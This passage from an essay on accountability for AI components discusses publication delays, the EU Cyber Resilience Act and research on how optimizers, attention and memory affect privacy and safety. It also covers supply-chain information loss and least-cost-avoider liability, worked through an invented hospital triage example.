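Researchers could also be required to look for certain problems, as some biologists have been. In 2012 the US government introduced a policy for federally funded research on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. If a project involved one of them and might have any of seven worrying effects, such as making a disease easier to transmit, it needed a review and a plan to reduce the risk. The policy did not cover general laboratory methods such as PCR, a way of copying DNA that is useful to nearly every biologist, including any who intend harm.

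A similar list for AI would match types of component with hazards that people have good reason to expect. Leakage between users would be an obvious hazard to list for memory modules, because GateMem already provides scripted episodes for testing it. Optimizers might have no entry yet. The list would have to change as evidence came in, and someone would need the authority to remove tests that no longer found problems.

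Small groups might be unable to comply. A company can assign a team to safety testing, whereas a memory paper may be the work of two doctoral students with a deadline. How hard it is to comply depends on whether a test already exists. Running a free public benchmark on a working method takes some time and computation, but reviewers already demand similar comparisons. Designing a reliable test for a new hazard can be a research project in its own right. It would therefore be reasonable to require a test only if its code and data are public and it runs on the equipment the researchers used for the paper.

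The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, suggests another way to protect small groups. Commercial products depend on free software whose authors could not meet a manufacturer's obligations. Legislators therefore created a category with lighter obligations, the open-source software steward. A steward is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, as far as it takes part in development, report weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. Authorities cannot fine it for breaching these duties. Volunteers who only contribute code are not stewards.

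Manufacturers must check the free components they use and report any weakness they find to whoever maintains the component. The reporting duty may be the part most worth copying. A firm that builds a triage assistant is far more likely than the inventors of its memory component to notice that it mixes up patients, and a report to the library's maintainers would help every other firm that uses the same code.

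For AI components, a steward could be the foundation behind a widely used software library. It could keep a public list of known problems with each optimizer and memory module and run the shared tests once, so that hundreds of authors don't have to. But a library run by a few volunteers without an organisation would have no steward, and neither would a method that exists only as a paper. Maintainers can usually patch security weaknesses, which isn't true of capability externalities. And the duties for stewards apply only from December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well they work without fines.

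### Delayed publication, open science and speech

Delaying publication is the most demanding of these duties and the only one that would slow the spread of capabilities. Companies already do it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position.

Delaying publication by universities would do considerable harm to open science. Other researchers find a component's faults by using it, and independent work revealed the trouble with using Muon to further train a model that its developer had trained with Adam. A delay would postpone such discoveries along with the misuse. If it applied only to published work, it would also widen the gap between universities and companies, because companies could go on using their unpublished methods. Howard's warning about concentrated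 power is more convincing here than it was against rules for large developers.

A legal delay might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and American courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case within months because other people had published similar information. If the government could not maintain an order about hydrogen bombs, it has poor prospects of maintaining one about optimizers. In Europe, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both expression and scientific research. The legislators who banned nonconsensual intimate images defended the ban as a "closely tailored" limit on expression,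 but a delay for every optimizer could hardly be described that way.

Most conferences are private and can set whatever conditions they like, so free-speech law restricts them much less. But authors can post a paper online the same day, and most do.

Delaying publication is worthwhile when someone can use the time to fix a problem, as in computer security. Researchers who find a weakness in a product usually tell its maker first and publish later, which gives the maker time to repair it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such weaknesses, normally allows 90 days. Nobody could make similar use of 90 days' notice of a new optimizer. But if the researchers in the triage case had discovered before publication that their memory component gave one patient's notes to another, and the library already contained their code, a few weeks' warning would have let the library's volunteers fix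 the flaw before everyone could learn from the paper how to exploit it.

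## Whether a component's effect on safety can be foreseen

Requiring researchers to disclose a component's effects or test it for hazards helps only if they can learn something useful before they publish. They might try to foresee how much the component will add to what AI can do, which matters most to people who think AI is advancing too fast. They might also try to foresee whether it will change a model's safety directly, for instance by making the model reveal more of its training data. A researcher may be able to predict one of these effects but not the other.

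### How much one component adds to what AI can do

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast training methods had improved as a whole. They assembled data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, its amount of training text and its loss on standard test texts. They then fitted this formula:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

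"Effective" means the real quantity multiplied by a factor that grows every year. If a newer model predicts as well as an older one twice its size, Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to better methods. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, though they cautioned that they had not observed a gain that large in their data.

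They could estimate the effect of one invention, the transformer, a 2017 design built around attention. Using it was equivalent to having about 7.2 times as much computation, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their method could not reliably estimate the effects of other innovations, and they recommended experiments for that.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped one part at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient. AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the simplest optimizer rule to small batches of data.

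The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a modern transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, but the measured figure was 7.9. A component's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the model, and its inventor cannot know what other people will combine it with.

### Why a small experiment can miss a large gain

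Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable, and found that the rest shrank with computation C at different rates:

transformer: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the advantage by about 1.9. Someone who compared the two designs using an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations would find the transformer about eight times as efficient. At 10²² operations, six tenfold steps later, the formula gives 8 × 1.9⁶, or nearly 400.

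An inventor with a small budget sees only the eightfold gain. If the fitted curves held far below the tested range, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, and in still smaller experiments the LSTM would look like the better design. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some future methods will also hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones.

Running experiments at several sizes helps, but not enough to give a reliable forecast. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total saving in compute since the LSTM, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

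How fast a design's advantage appears to grow also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a new design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Its advantage over LSTMs would still appear to grow by about 63% a year, only because developers train larger models each year.

Optimizers seem easier to predict. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between AdamW and SGD stayed about the same as models grew, although they did not test Muon. But an optimizer's rating depends on how people use it. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* reports that the reference version of Muon took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also more sensitive to poor settings. With one setting drawn at random from a fixed pool, it fell an average of 13.66% short of the best result, compared with 7.52% for AdamW.

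The sixfold yearly improvement used earlier to value Muon at four to five months of progress is also very uncertain. It comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one measure of ability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation improves ability when the methods stay the same, and credited the remaining improvement to better methods. Depending on the family, the yearly gain ranged from 1-fold, which is no gain, to 50-fold. Muon's halving of computation would be worth about two months of progress at the 50-fold rate and eight months at the 2024 study's rate. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

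The inventor of a new architecture is often poorly placed to foresee how much it will increase capability. The developers with the largest computers will usually be the first to see the increase.

### What changes when only the optimizer changes

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of optimizer affects the finished model as well as the speed of training. A neural network's training loss has many low points, and different optimizers can end up in different ones. If there were only one, every optimizer would reach it and only the speed would differ.

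In one demonstration, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits one pair at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. When trained with the Adam optimizer, it ended up accurate only on the last pair. Shampoo, which takes some account of how parameters affect one another, let it keep some accuracy on the earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and they did not measure safety.

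Forgetting could still matter for safety, because models learn to refuse dangerous requests and later training can undo that. The evidence on Muon is mixed. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) took models with 60 million parameters and trained them further on school mathematics problems. When the original training had used a lot of data, the models first trained with Muon forgot more than those first trained with AdamW, regardless of which optimizer was used for the further training. With less data, the models first trained with AdamW forgot more, so a small experiment would have misled Muon's inventors.

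*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found almost no difference in forgetting between Muon and AdamW in models with 1.2 billion parameters, when further training had changed the models' predictions by the same amount. Both papers tested general skills, so neither shows whether a model would stop refusing harmful requests.

Muon may also change what a model memorises. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) mixed corrupted text, which had no pattern left to learn, into the training data. Models trained with Muon memorised more of the corrupted text than those trained with AdamW or SGD, and began earlier, but they memorised less of the clean text. This could harm or help privacy, depending on the information. A model trained with Muon could memorise more patient identification numbers, which are closer to the corrupted text because they can't be worked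 out from a pattern, but fewer of the ordinary sentences in the same records, which are closer to the clean text.

Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tested privacy more directly. They trained small image classifiers with Muon, SGD and Adam, then tried to reconstruct the training images from the trained parameters alone. In the main experiments, which included networks trained on 500 images, Muon's reconstructions were closest to the originals, SGD's showed coarser structure, and Adam's were mostly unrecognisable. SGD leaked about as much as Muon with fewer images, and as much or more in some network designs. Adam was consistently the most resistant, though Habani and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee privacy. The results also may not carry over from these classifiers to a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

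The choice between Muon and SGD made little difference to robustness. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate alterations that are invisible to people but cause mistakes. They changed the optimizer but kept the rest of the training recipe. When tested against several kinds of alteration at once, the smallest network still classified the following percentages of images correctly.

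| Optimizer | Best version saved during training | Final version |
|---|---:|---:|
| SGD | 40.37 | 35.07 |
| Muon | 39.27 | 37.83 |
| AdamW | 36.53 | 32.38 |

SGD did slightly better than Muon if training stopped at the best moment, but Muon did better if training ran to the end. AdamW did worse than both. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, SGD did better than Muon. Adam, a close relative of AdamW, did best in the privacy tests, so no optimizer was the safest across all these experiments.

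An optimizer can also affect how long a safety measure lasts. Developers sometimes try to make a trained model "unlearn" private or dangerous information. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compared optimizers for unlearning and found that cruder ones, which use less precise information about the gradient, can make it harder for later parameter changes to reverse the removal. People usually choose an optimizer for its efficiency, which could be the wrong criterion for unlearning.

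None of these experiments measured whether changing only the optimizer makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which used three training methods to teach three models to refuse. Both the method and the model affected how refusal worked internally and how reliably the researchers could steer it. But the models were Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which come from three different companies, so they differed in their original training data and much else. The result is a reason to test components one at a time, but it doesn't show which component made the difference.

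### Attention and memory

Attention designs can differ sharply in how well they handle poor data. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) trained the same kind of image model with five versions of attention on noisy and corrupted data. Linear attention, which needs less computation, sometimes failed completely. A version that also balances how much attention each piece of the input receives kept the largest share of its normal performance.

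*From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared attention with other architectures in language models, using the same data and scale. The test put a false statement in the model's input. Models with attention repeated the falsehood in at least 93% of the cases where it conflicted with other information, even when they had learned the correct fact in training. Other architectures turned the same defect into errors at very different rates. If the triage assistant's memory retrieves the wrong patient's medication list, the model is therefore unlikely to reject it. The paper similarly concludes that filtering the model's input matters more than what the model learned in training.

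An effect cannot always be assigned to one component, however. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) replaced learned attention with fixed, random attention to see what the learned version contributes. Most memorisation took place in the transformer's other layers, but learned attention added a noticeable amount by working with them. If a model memorises a patient's record, the designer of its attention mechanism is responsible for part of that in a technical sense, though nobody could say how large a part. Some designs also make a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

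The evidence on memory modules bears most directly on safety. In the medical episodes of the GateMem tests described at the start, only the memory method changed, and the best method failed the privacy checks about a third as often as the worst, so the memory's design clearly affects privacy. Even the best method failed more than one check in ten, which is far too many for a hospital.

Memory can also fail by losing information it should keep. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) tested chat assistants with 500 questions about earlier conversations, including some where a fact had since changed and some where the assistants should have said they didn't know. Accuracy fell by about 30% when the assistants had to remember information across a long series of conversations. An assistant that forgets a patient takes a blood thinner can be as dangerous as one that retrieves another patient's medication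 list.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

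Developers adopted the Muon optimizer, for example, for very large models within about a year of its publication in 2024, but the experiments on robustness and on reconstructing training images appeared only in 2026. Anyone who now decides that Muon leaks too much training data can choose another optimizer for the next model, but cannot remove Muon's influence from an existing model without retraining it.

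Attention is even harder to replace because developers have built their software, and increasingly their chips, around it. An external memory is the easiest of the three because a hospital's supplier, for example, can separate the patients' notes, change the search method or switch the memory off without retraining the model.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. This standard is useful for components because it doesn't require their inventors to predict the future. By this standard, a memory whose entries people can read and delete is better than one that stores facts in the model's parameters.

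The dilemma is also weaker when the duty is modest, because a researcher can name one likely fault without foreseeing every consequence of a method.

### Which hazards a researcher could have named

In the triage memory case, the researchers could have named the hazard at publication. When one store holds notes on several people, the closest match to a question will sometimes belong to the wrong person, and they could have seen this without knowing anything about hospitals. They could also have tested it in an afternoon by storing invented notes on two similar people together. They could not have predicted the man with the bleed in his skull, but under the foresight test it is enough that this kind of error was likely.

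Muon's inventors had much less evidence to work from. Haim and colleagues had reconstructed training images from networks trained with gradient descent in 2022, so a privacy specialist might have wondered whether a new optimizer would make this easier or harder. But no one could have answered reliably from what was known in 2024, and the later results depend on the network and the amount of data. At most, the inventors could have written that they had measured speed and loss but had not checked memorisation or privacy. That would have been true and easy to write, but it would not have identified a hazard.

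The inventors of attention could have foreseen even less. Researchers first used it in translation systems, years before anyone gave a language model a long file of retrieved documents and expected it to detect the false ones. Someone who publishes a new version of attention today can foresee more, because tests with corrupted data and planted falsehoods now exist.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

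What is missing is an experiment that changes one component at a time in language models of increasing size and measures safety as well as loss. Researchers could combine two optimizers with two attention designs, which gives four kinds of model. They would train each kind with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, three times at each size with different random starting values, and otherwise use the same data and the same safety training. The total is

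12 × (10¹⁹ + 10²⁰ + 10²¹ + 10²²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations,

or a little over 1% of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. That is too much for most university groups but easily affordable for a large developer or a government. External memory modules would add little to the cost, because researchers can attach several of them in turn to the same finished model.

For each model, the researchers would measure how often it refuses dangerous requests before and after further training, how much private text it has memorised, how easily altered inputs mislead it, and how often it confuses one user with another when a memory is attached. They would need to compare models both at equal computation and at equal loss. Otherwise, a better optimizer might appear to cause memorisation even though any equally capable model would memorise as much.

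Most importantly, the inventors of each component should see only the results from the smallest models and publish their predictions for the largest before anyone trains those. If the differences between optimizers turn out no larger than the differences between repeated runs, an optimizer's inventor has nothing to disclose. If the differences are real and the predictions are right, we can reasonably expect inventors to run the small test before they publish. If real differences appear only in the largest models, the inventors could not have known about them, and only the developers who train models of that size can test for them.

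## Whether knowledge and responsibility survive the handover between layers

A researcher who foresees a hazard still has to get the warning to someone who can act on it. In the triase case, the university's paper stated from the start that the tests involved one user at a time. That information had to pass from the researchers to the library's volunteers, then to the model developer, the software firm and the hospital, and it could have stopped at any of them. Responsibility can get lost in the same way, because it is hard to blame people for a hazard they had never heard of.

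### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. By his criteria, officials are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. When hundreds of people contribute to a decision, each may truthfully say that they saw only part of it or could not have changed it. Thompson rejected the idea that nobody is then to blame, and he wanted citizens to keep judging officials as individuals. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, reports that he also proposed adding oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties.

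The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computers in 1996. Organisations produce most software, often using parts that other organisations wrote. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, and no single person was behind all of them.

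When many people contribute to a harm, it is harder to assign blame and prevent accidents than to arrange compensation. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, this problem has prompted arguments for strict liability and for enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the harm its activities cause even if nobody can identify an employee at fault. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles to AI accountability into nine categories, including supply chains that cross organisations and causes that nobody can trace, and describes them as conditions under which accountability cannot be achieved. That is too strong if accountability includes compensation, since a legislature can decide in advance who pays, although such a rule does not ensure that a warning reaches the hospital.

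### How engineers see their own part

Programmers divide large systems into modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI and found that this way of working also affects whom they hold responsible. Most acknowledged that AI can do harm, but they usually thought that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it.

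One academic had developed a general procedure for optimising models, which makes him the closest of the group to a component researcher. He saw no way to abuse it beyond the ways people can already abuse machine learning. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns a pipe into a gun barrel. A third built translation demonstrations on an open-source framework. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, which other people had written, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

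Widder and Nafus criticise the academic for overlooking that his procedure also makes harmful systems work better. They are right, but their criticism gives him nothing to act on, and he would not have to mention this effect under NeurIPS's guidance. The translation developer's case is more worrying, because he knew the output could be biased and assumed the next engineer would know it too, but had no way to check.

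Documentation suffered from the same division of labour. One team had a contractor write its first model card, partly because such tasks could take surprisingly long. A contractor may not know which tests the team skipped. Some participants did want closer contact with users, and one wanted to know where people used his software and for what purpose.

The study cannot show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals. Of the 27 participants, only four were university researchers and all but one were men. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released and before the AI Act gave developers legal reasons to care about their customers' needs.

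### The accountability horizon

Even an engineer who wants to warn users may not know who they are. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see. A firm generally knows which companies it has contracts with, but knows much less about their other suppliers and customers. For example, universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition, and a university and Amazon may each be unaware that the other is involved. Cobbe and colleagues note that companies selling AI as an online service typically do little, if anything, to check who their customers are or what they intend.

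*Position is Power* (2025) describes a small-scale version of the problem in system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. The model developer, the software firm and the deployer may each add a system prompt, and each sees only its own. If two prompts conflict, the deployer sees the odd behaviour but not the instruction that caused it.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not know its risks:

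- A supplier knows about a risk but keeps it confidential.
- A supplier doesn't know that it has created one.
- The risk comes from the way several suppliers' parts interact, and appears only in use.

Disclosure rules help mainly with the first. The triage error combines the other two, since nobody knew that the memory mixed up patients, and the fault appeared only when a shared store was used on a busy ward.

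### What the map of the supply chain adds

Cen and colleagues, whose map of the AI industry appeared at the start, also measured how concentrated the industry is. They squared each company's share of the recorded links and added up the squares. Dividing one by this total gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. For example, two companies with half the links each give 1 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2.

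| Part of the industry | Companies on the map | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| All links between companies | 3,677 | 51 |
| Computing and chips | 740 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |

A fault in one of the central companies can therefore reach many others. The map shows 852 organisations within two supply steps of OpenAI and 1,019 within two steps of Google. Some of these routes are indirect, as when ByteDance obtained OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

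Concentration helps an investigator somewhat, because there are only a few large suppliers to ask. But if most AI products depend on the same few companies, finding that a faulty product depends on one of them is weak evidence that the company caused the fault.

The figures have large gaps. They count publicly reported links, not sales or technical dependence, and the search began with model developers, so they were bound to look central. About 80% of the links recorded in a given month appear in only one document, which suggests that many others never became public. The recorded links seem fairly reliable. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

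In the triage case, the map might show that the software firm buys from the model developer, but it would not show which version of the model the firm uses or that the model came with a particular memory library. An investigator would still need the companies' own records.

### When a downstream firm cannot explain or correct a result

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics and small experiments to study what firms lose when they build on other firms' models. The first case study is about explaining decisions, which is commonly done by estimating how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose a hiring tool relies on another company's CV-scoring service. To explain a decision this way, the tool's developer has to multiply two estimates, one of how the score changes with the CV and one of how the tool's result changes with the score.

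Errors in the estimates multiply as well. If five firms in a row each overstate an effect by 10%, the combined estimate is too high by a factor of

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

or 61%. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but Hopkins, Cen and colleagues proved that the expected error can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They then simulated chains of small neural networks. As the chains became longer or had more suppliers at each step, the combined explanations drifted further from those calculated with access to every model. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would generally have had to change more to get accepted.

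A firm could avoid this by testing the whole chain directly, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries to each supplier's model, which Hopkins, Cen and colleagues assume is too expensive. This is an argument for giving firms cheap access to suppliers' models for testing, as well as documents.

The second case study examines correcting a supplier's choices. The researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a model may learn to classify the background instead of the bird. The upstream developer trained a base model to treat the two backgrounds equally by some fairness standard, and the downstream developer trained it further using its own standard.

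The downstream developer could undo the upstream choice, but the more strongly the base model had enforced its standard, the less accuracy the downstream developer could get at a given level of fairness. The upstream standard also affected the achievable results more than the downstream one did. A firm in this position might test its product carefully, find it disappointing, and never learn that another base model would have done better. The results come from small image models, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

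Examining the finished model may not reveal the cause either. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because different combinations of data and training can produce the same behaviour. The comparison fits an optimizer well, because the optimizer affects all of a model's parameters. It fits an external memory less well, since an investigator can switch the memory off and see whether the assistant still confuses patients.

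### Who can stop or repair the harm

Finding the cause is only useful if someone can do something about it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues argue that a remedy has to be possible and that the necessary parties have to agree to it or be forced to. They compare three kinds of market using their hospital example, in which a speech-to-text update makes a sepsis detector miss cases.

If one company makes all the hospital's tools, it can trace and repair the fault without asking anyone. But the hospital may be unable to drop the faulty tool without dropping the rest, and the company has little incentive to admit a mistake. If one company makes both AI tools and another runs the patient records, the records company is well placed to notice that the transcripts changed just before the sepsis alerts got worse, but it cannot repair the tools.

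If every tool comes from a different company, the hospital can replace the sepsis detector whenever it likes, but this may achieve nothing because the new detector could read the same faulty transcripts. The maker of the old one might lose the contract without learning that the speech-to-text company existed. This example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often repairs fail.

### What lost information means for each position

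Regulating only how AI is used puts the duties on the organisation usually furthest from the original design decisions. Supporters can answer that a deployer can test the assistant without knowing about the memory library. A hospital that entered two invented patients with similar names might well have found the fault. It could then have stopped using the shared store, but it could not have rewritten the memory or warned other hospitals' suppliers. Reed and colleagues reasonably conclude that the user should remain primarily responsible, while regulation recognises the suppliers' part in creating the risk.

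The map gives some support for placing the main burden on developers, because a small number of central companies can reach many others. Developers can warn all their direct customers at once. However, they often cannot see what those customers' customers do, so they are best suited to duties concerning the model itself.

Repeated handovers do the most damage when duties are divided. The triage warning needs four handovers to get from the researchers to the hospital. If each party independently passes it on nine times in ten, it arrives with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. At seven times in ten, the probability falls to 0.24. Article 25's information duties could make some of these handovers more reliable, but they do not apply to the researchers or the volunteers.

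Component researchers usually don't know who uses their work, so it would be unreasonable to make them monitor its use. They can still publish a warning that anyone can read, so that it doesn't have to be passed from layer to layer. They also need a way to hear about problems, such as the reports to maintainers that the Cyber Resilience Act requires for security weaknesses.

### Whether documents and inventories close the gap

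Defenders of divided duties can reply that nobody needs to see the whole chain. European food law requires each business to record whom it bought from and which businesses it sold to, and inspectors can follow a contaminated ingredient from one record to the next. For AI, the equivalents would be model cards and software bills of materials, which list a program's components.

The evidence on model cards is mixed. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 75,000 models on Hugging Face. Fewer than half had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The sections a triage firm would need, on limitations and evaluation, were among those that card authors completed least often.

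Large developers also leave a lot undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although changes to the questions make the two years hard to compare. The companies disclosed especially little about training data and how people used the models after release.

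There appear to be no comparable figures for how often AI vendors give customers a component inventory. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw one up from December 2027, but the inventory need only cover top-level components, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. An inventory that stops at the top level would list the model in the triage assistant but might omit the memory library inside it.

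So documentation narrows the gap, but current practice leaves much of it open. Letting later firms add to a model card, as Widder and Nafus suggest, would help. The software firm could then record the results of trying the memory with shared accounts, and the next customer would see them. That would also cover some risks the original supplier could not have known about.

### How to measure the loss

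A regulator could measure how much information gets lost. It could select several hundred AI products in use, obtain the companies' records and trace each supply chain back to the published methods it relies on. For each chain, investigators would choose a limitation that someone upstream had documented and ask every company further down whether it knew about it. The answers would show which handover usually loses the warnings.

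The regulator could also test remedies. When a new, minor limitation is found, it could notify half of the supply chains only through their suppliers and post the notices for the other half in a public register that deployers had agreed to check. After 30 days, it would count how many deployers in each group had received the warning and how many had changed anything. It could also plant harmless faults in test copies of some products and measure how long the companies took to find the layer responsible, as food companies do in practice recalls.

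If warnings mostly reach deployers, the case for regulating only uses becomes much stronger. If they tend to stop at model developers or system providers, duties to pass them on are worth imposing. If the public register works far better than passing warnings down the chain, a short entry from a component researcher could do more good than a long series of contracts. And if companies with complete records still cannot locate the planted faults, better records won't solve the problem, and lawmakers will have to decide who pays when no one can tell who caused the harm, perhaps through a shared compensation fund.

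## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

Even if every warning reached the hospital, someone would still have to act on it, and acting would cost some parties in the triage case far more than others. Many legal economists think liability should depend on those costs. They want to minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions to society, so they accept accidents that would cost more to prevent than the harm they cause.

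### The least-cost avoider and the Hand formula

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the least-cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If several parties could each have prevented an accident alone, the court should make the one that could have done so most cheaply bear the loss. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody else spends money duplicating it. The rule applies whether that party is the injurer, the victim or a third person (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998).

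The Hand formula is a test of whether a party should have taken a precaution at all. It comes from an American case of 1947 about a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if

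B < P × L

Economists usually apply the formula to one extra precaution at a time, so P is how much that precaution lowers the probability of harm. If a watchman costs $100 and lowers the chance of a $20,000 loss by one percentage point, he prevents $200 in losses on average, so the owner should hire him.

Even in Hand's own case, more than one party was at fault. A tug's crew had handled the mooring lines badly, and the barge's owner had nobody aboard to call for help. The court let the owner recover full compensation for the damage from the first collision but only part of the loss from the sinking, which someone on board could have prevented.

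### The triage case in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 20 hospitals use the triage assistant, each has a 5% chance per year of a serious mix-up between patients, and each mix-up causes $1 million of harm. The expected harm is 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $1 million a year. Each party could take one precaution.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Fall in expected harm | Net saving |
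|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory researchers test the store with notes on two similar people and report the result | $2,000 | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| Model developer tests shared use and warns its customers | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Software firm keeps each patient's notes separate | $150,000 | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| Hospitals have a second nurse check the notes, at $30,000 each | $600,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

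Each precaution passes the Hand test on its own. The researchers' precaution costs by far the least, and each dollar they spend prevents $50 of harm. But their warning may get lost or ignored, so $900,000 of expected harm remains. The software firm is the best choice if only one party acts, because its precaution saves the most after costs.

The savings in the table can't be added together, because the precautions partly prevent the same accidents. Once the firm has separated the notes, only $100,000 of expected harm is left, so spending $600,000 on second nurses would cost more than it could save. The researchers' test would still be worth its $2,000 if it prevented more than 2% of the remaining harm.

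Now suppose only two hospitals use the assistant. Expected harm falls to $100,000, and separating the notes would prevent $90,000 of it but still cost $150,000. The two hospitals' checks would cost $60,000 and prevent $80,000 of harm, a net saving of $20,000. The researchers' test would save $8,000. The hospitals are now the best choice, although the software is the same.

A software firm pays for a change once, whereas every hospital has to pay for its own nurses, so precautions higher up the supply chain become better value as a product spreads. That is a good economic reason to ask more of developers than of individual deployers. It is harder to apply to researchers, because they publish before anyone knows how many hospitals will use their method.

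Existing research gives some support for placing liability upstream. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses in which developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders, and operators can do less to prevent harm as a system becomes more autonomous or the developer knows more than they do. But these analyses compare developers with operators, so they don't settle whether the model developer or the software firm should act, which is the harder choice in the triage case.

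### When one party's care is not enough

As Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out, the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that one party can prevent the accident without help. Often the parties' precautions depend on each other. Society's aim is then to minimise

x + y + p(x, y) × h

where x and y are what two parties spend on care, p is the probability of an accident given both amounts, and h is the harm.

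In the table above, nurses always open the right patient's record. Suppose instead that they often open the wrong one unless they scan the patient's wristband first, which costs each hospital $5,000 a year, or $100,000 in total. Without scanning, the firm's separate notes prevent only $200,000 of harm, a net saving of $50,000. Scanning without separate notes prevents nothing, because the store still mixes the patients up. Together, the two precautions prevent $900,000 of harm for $250,000, a net saving of $650,000.

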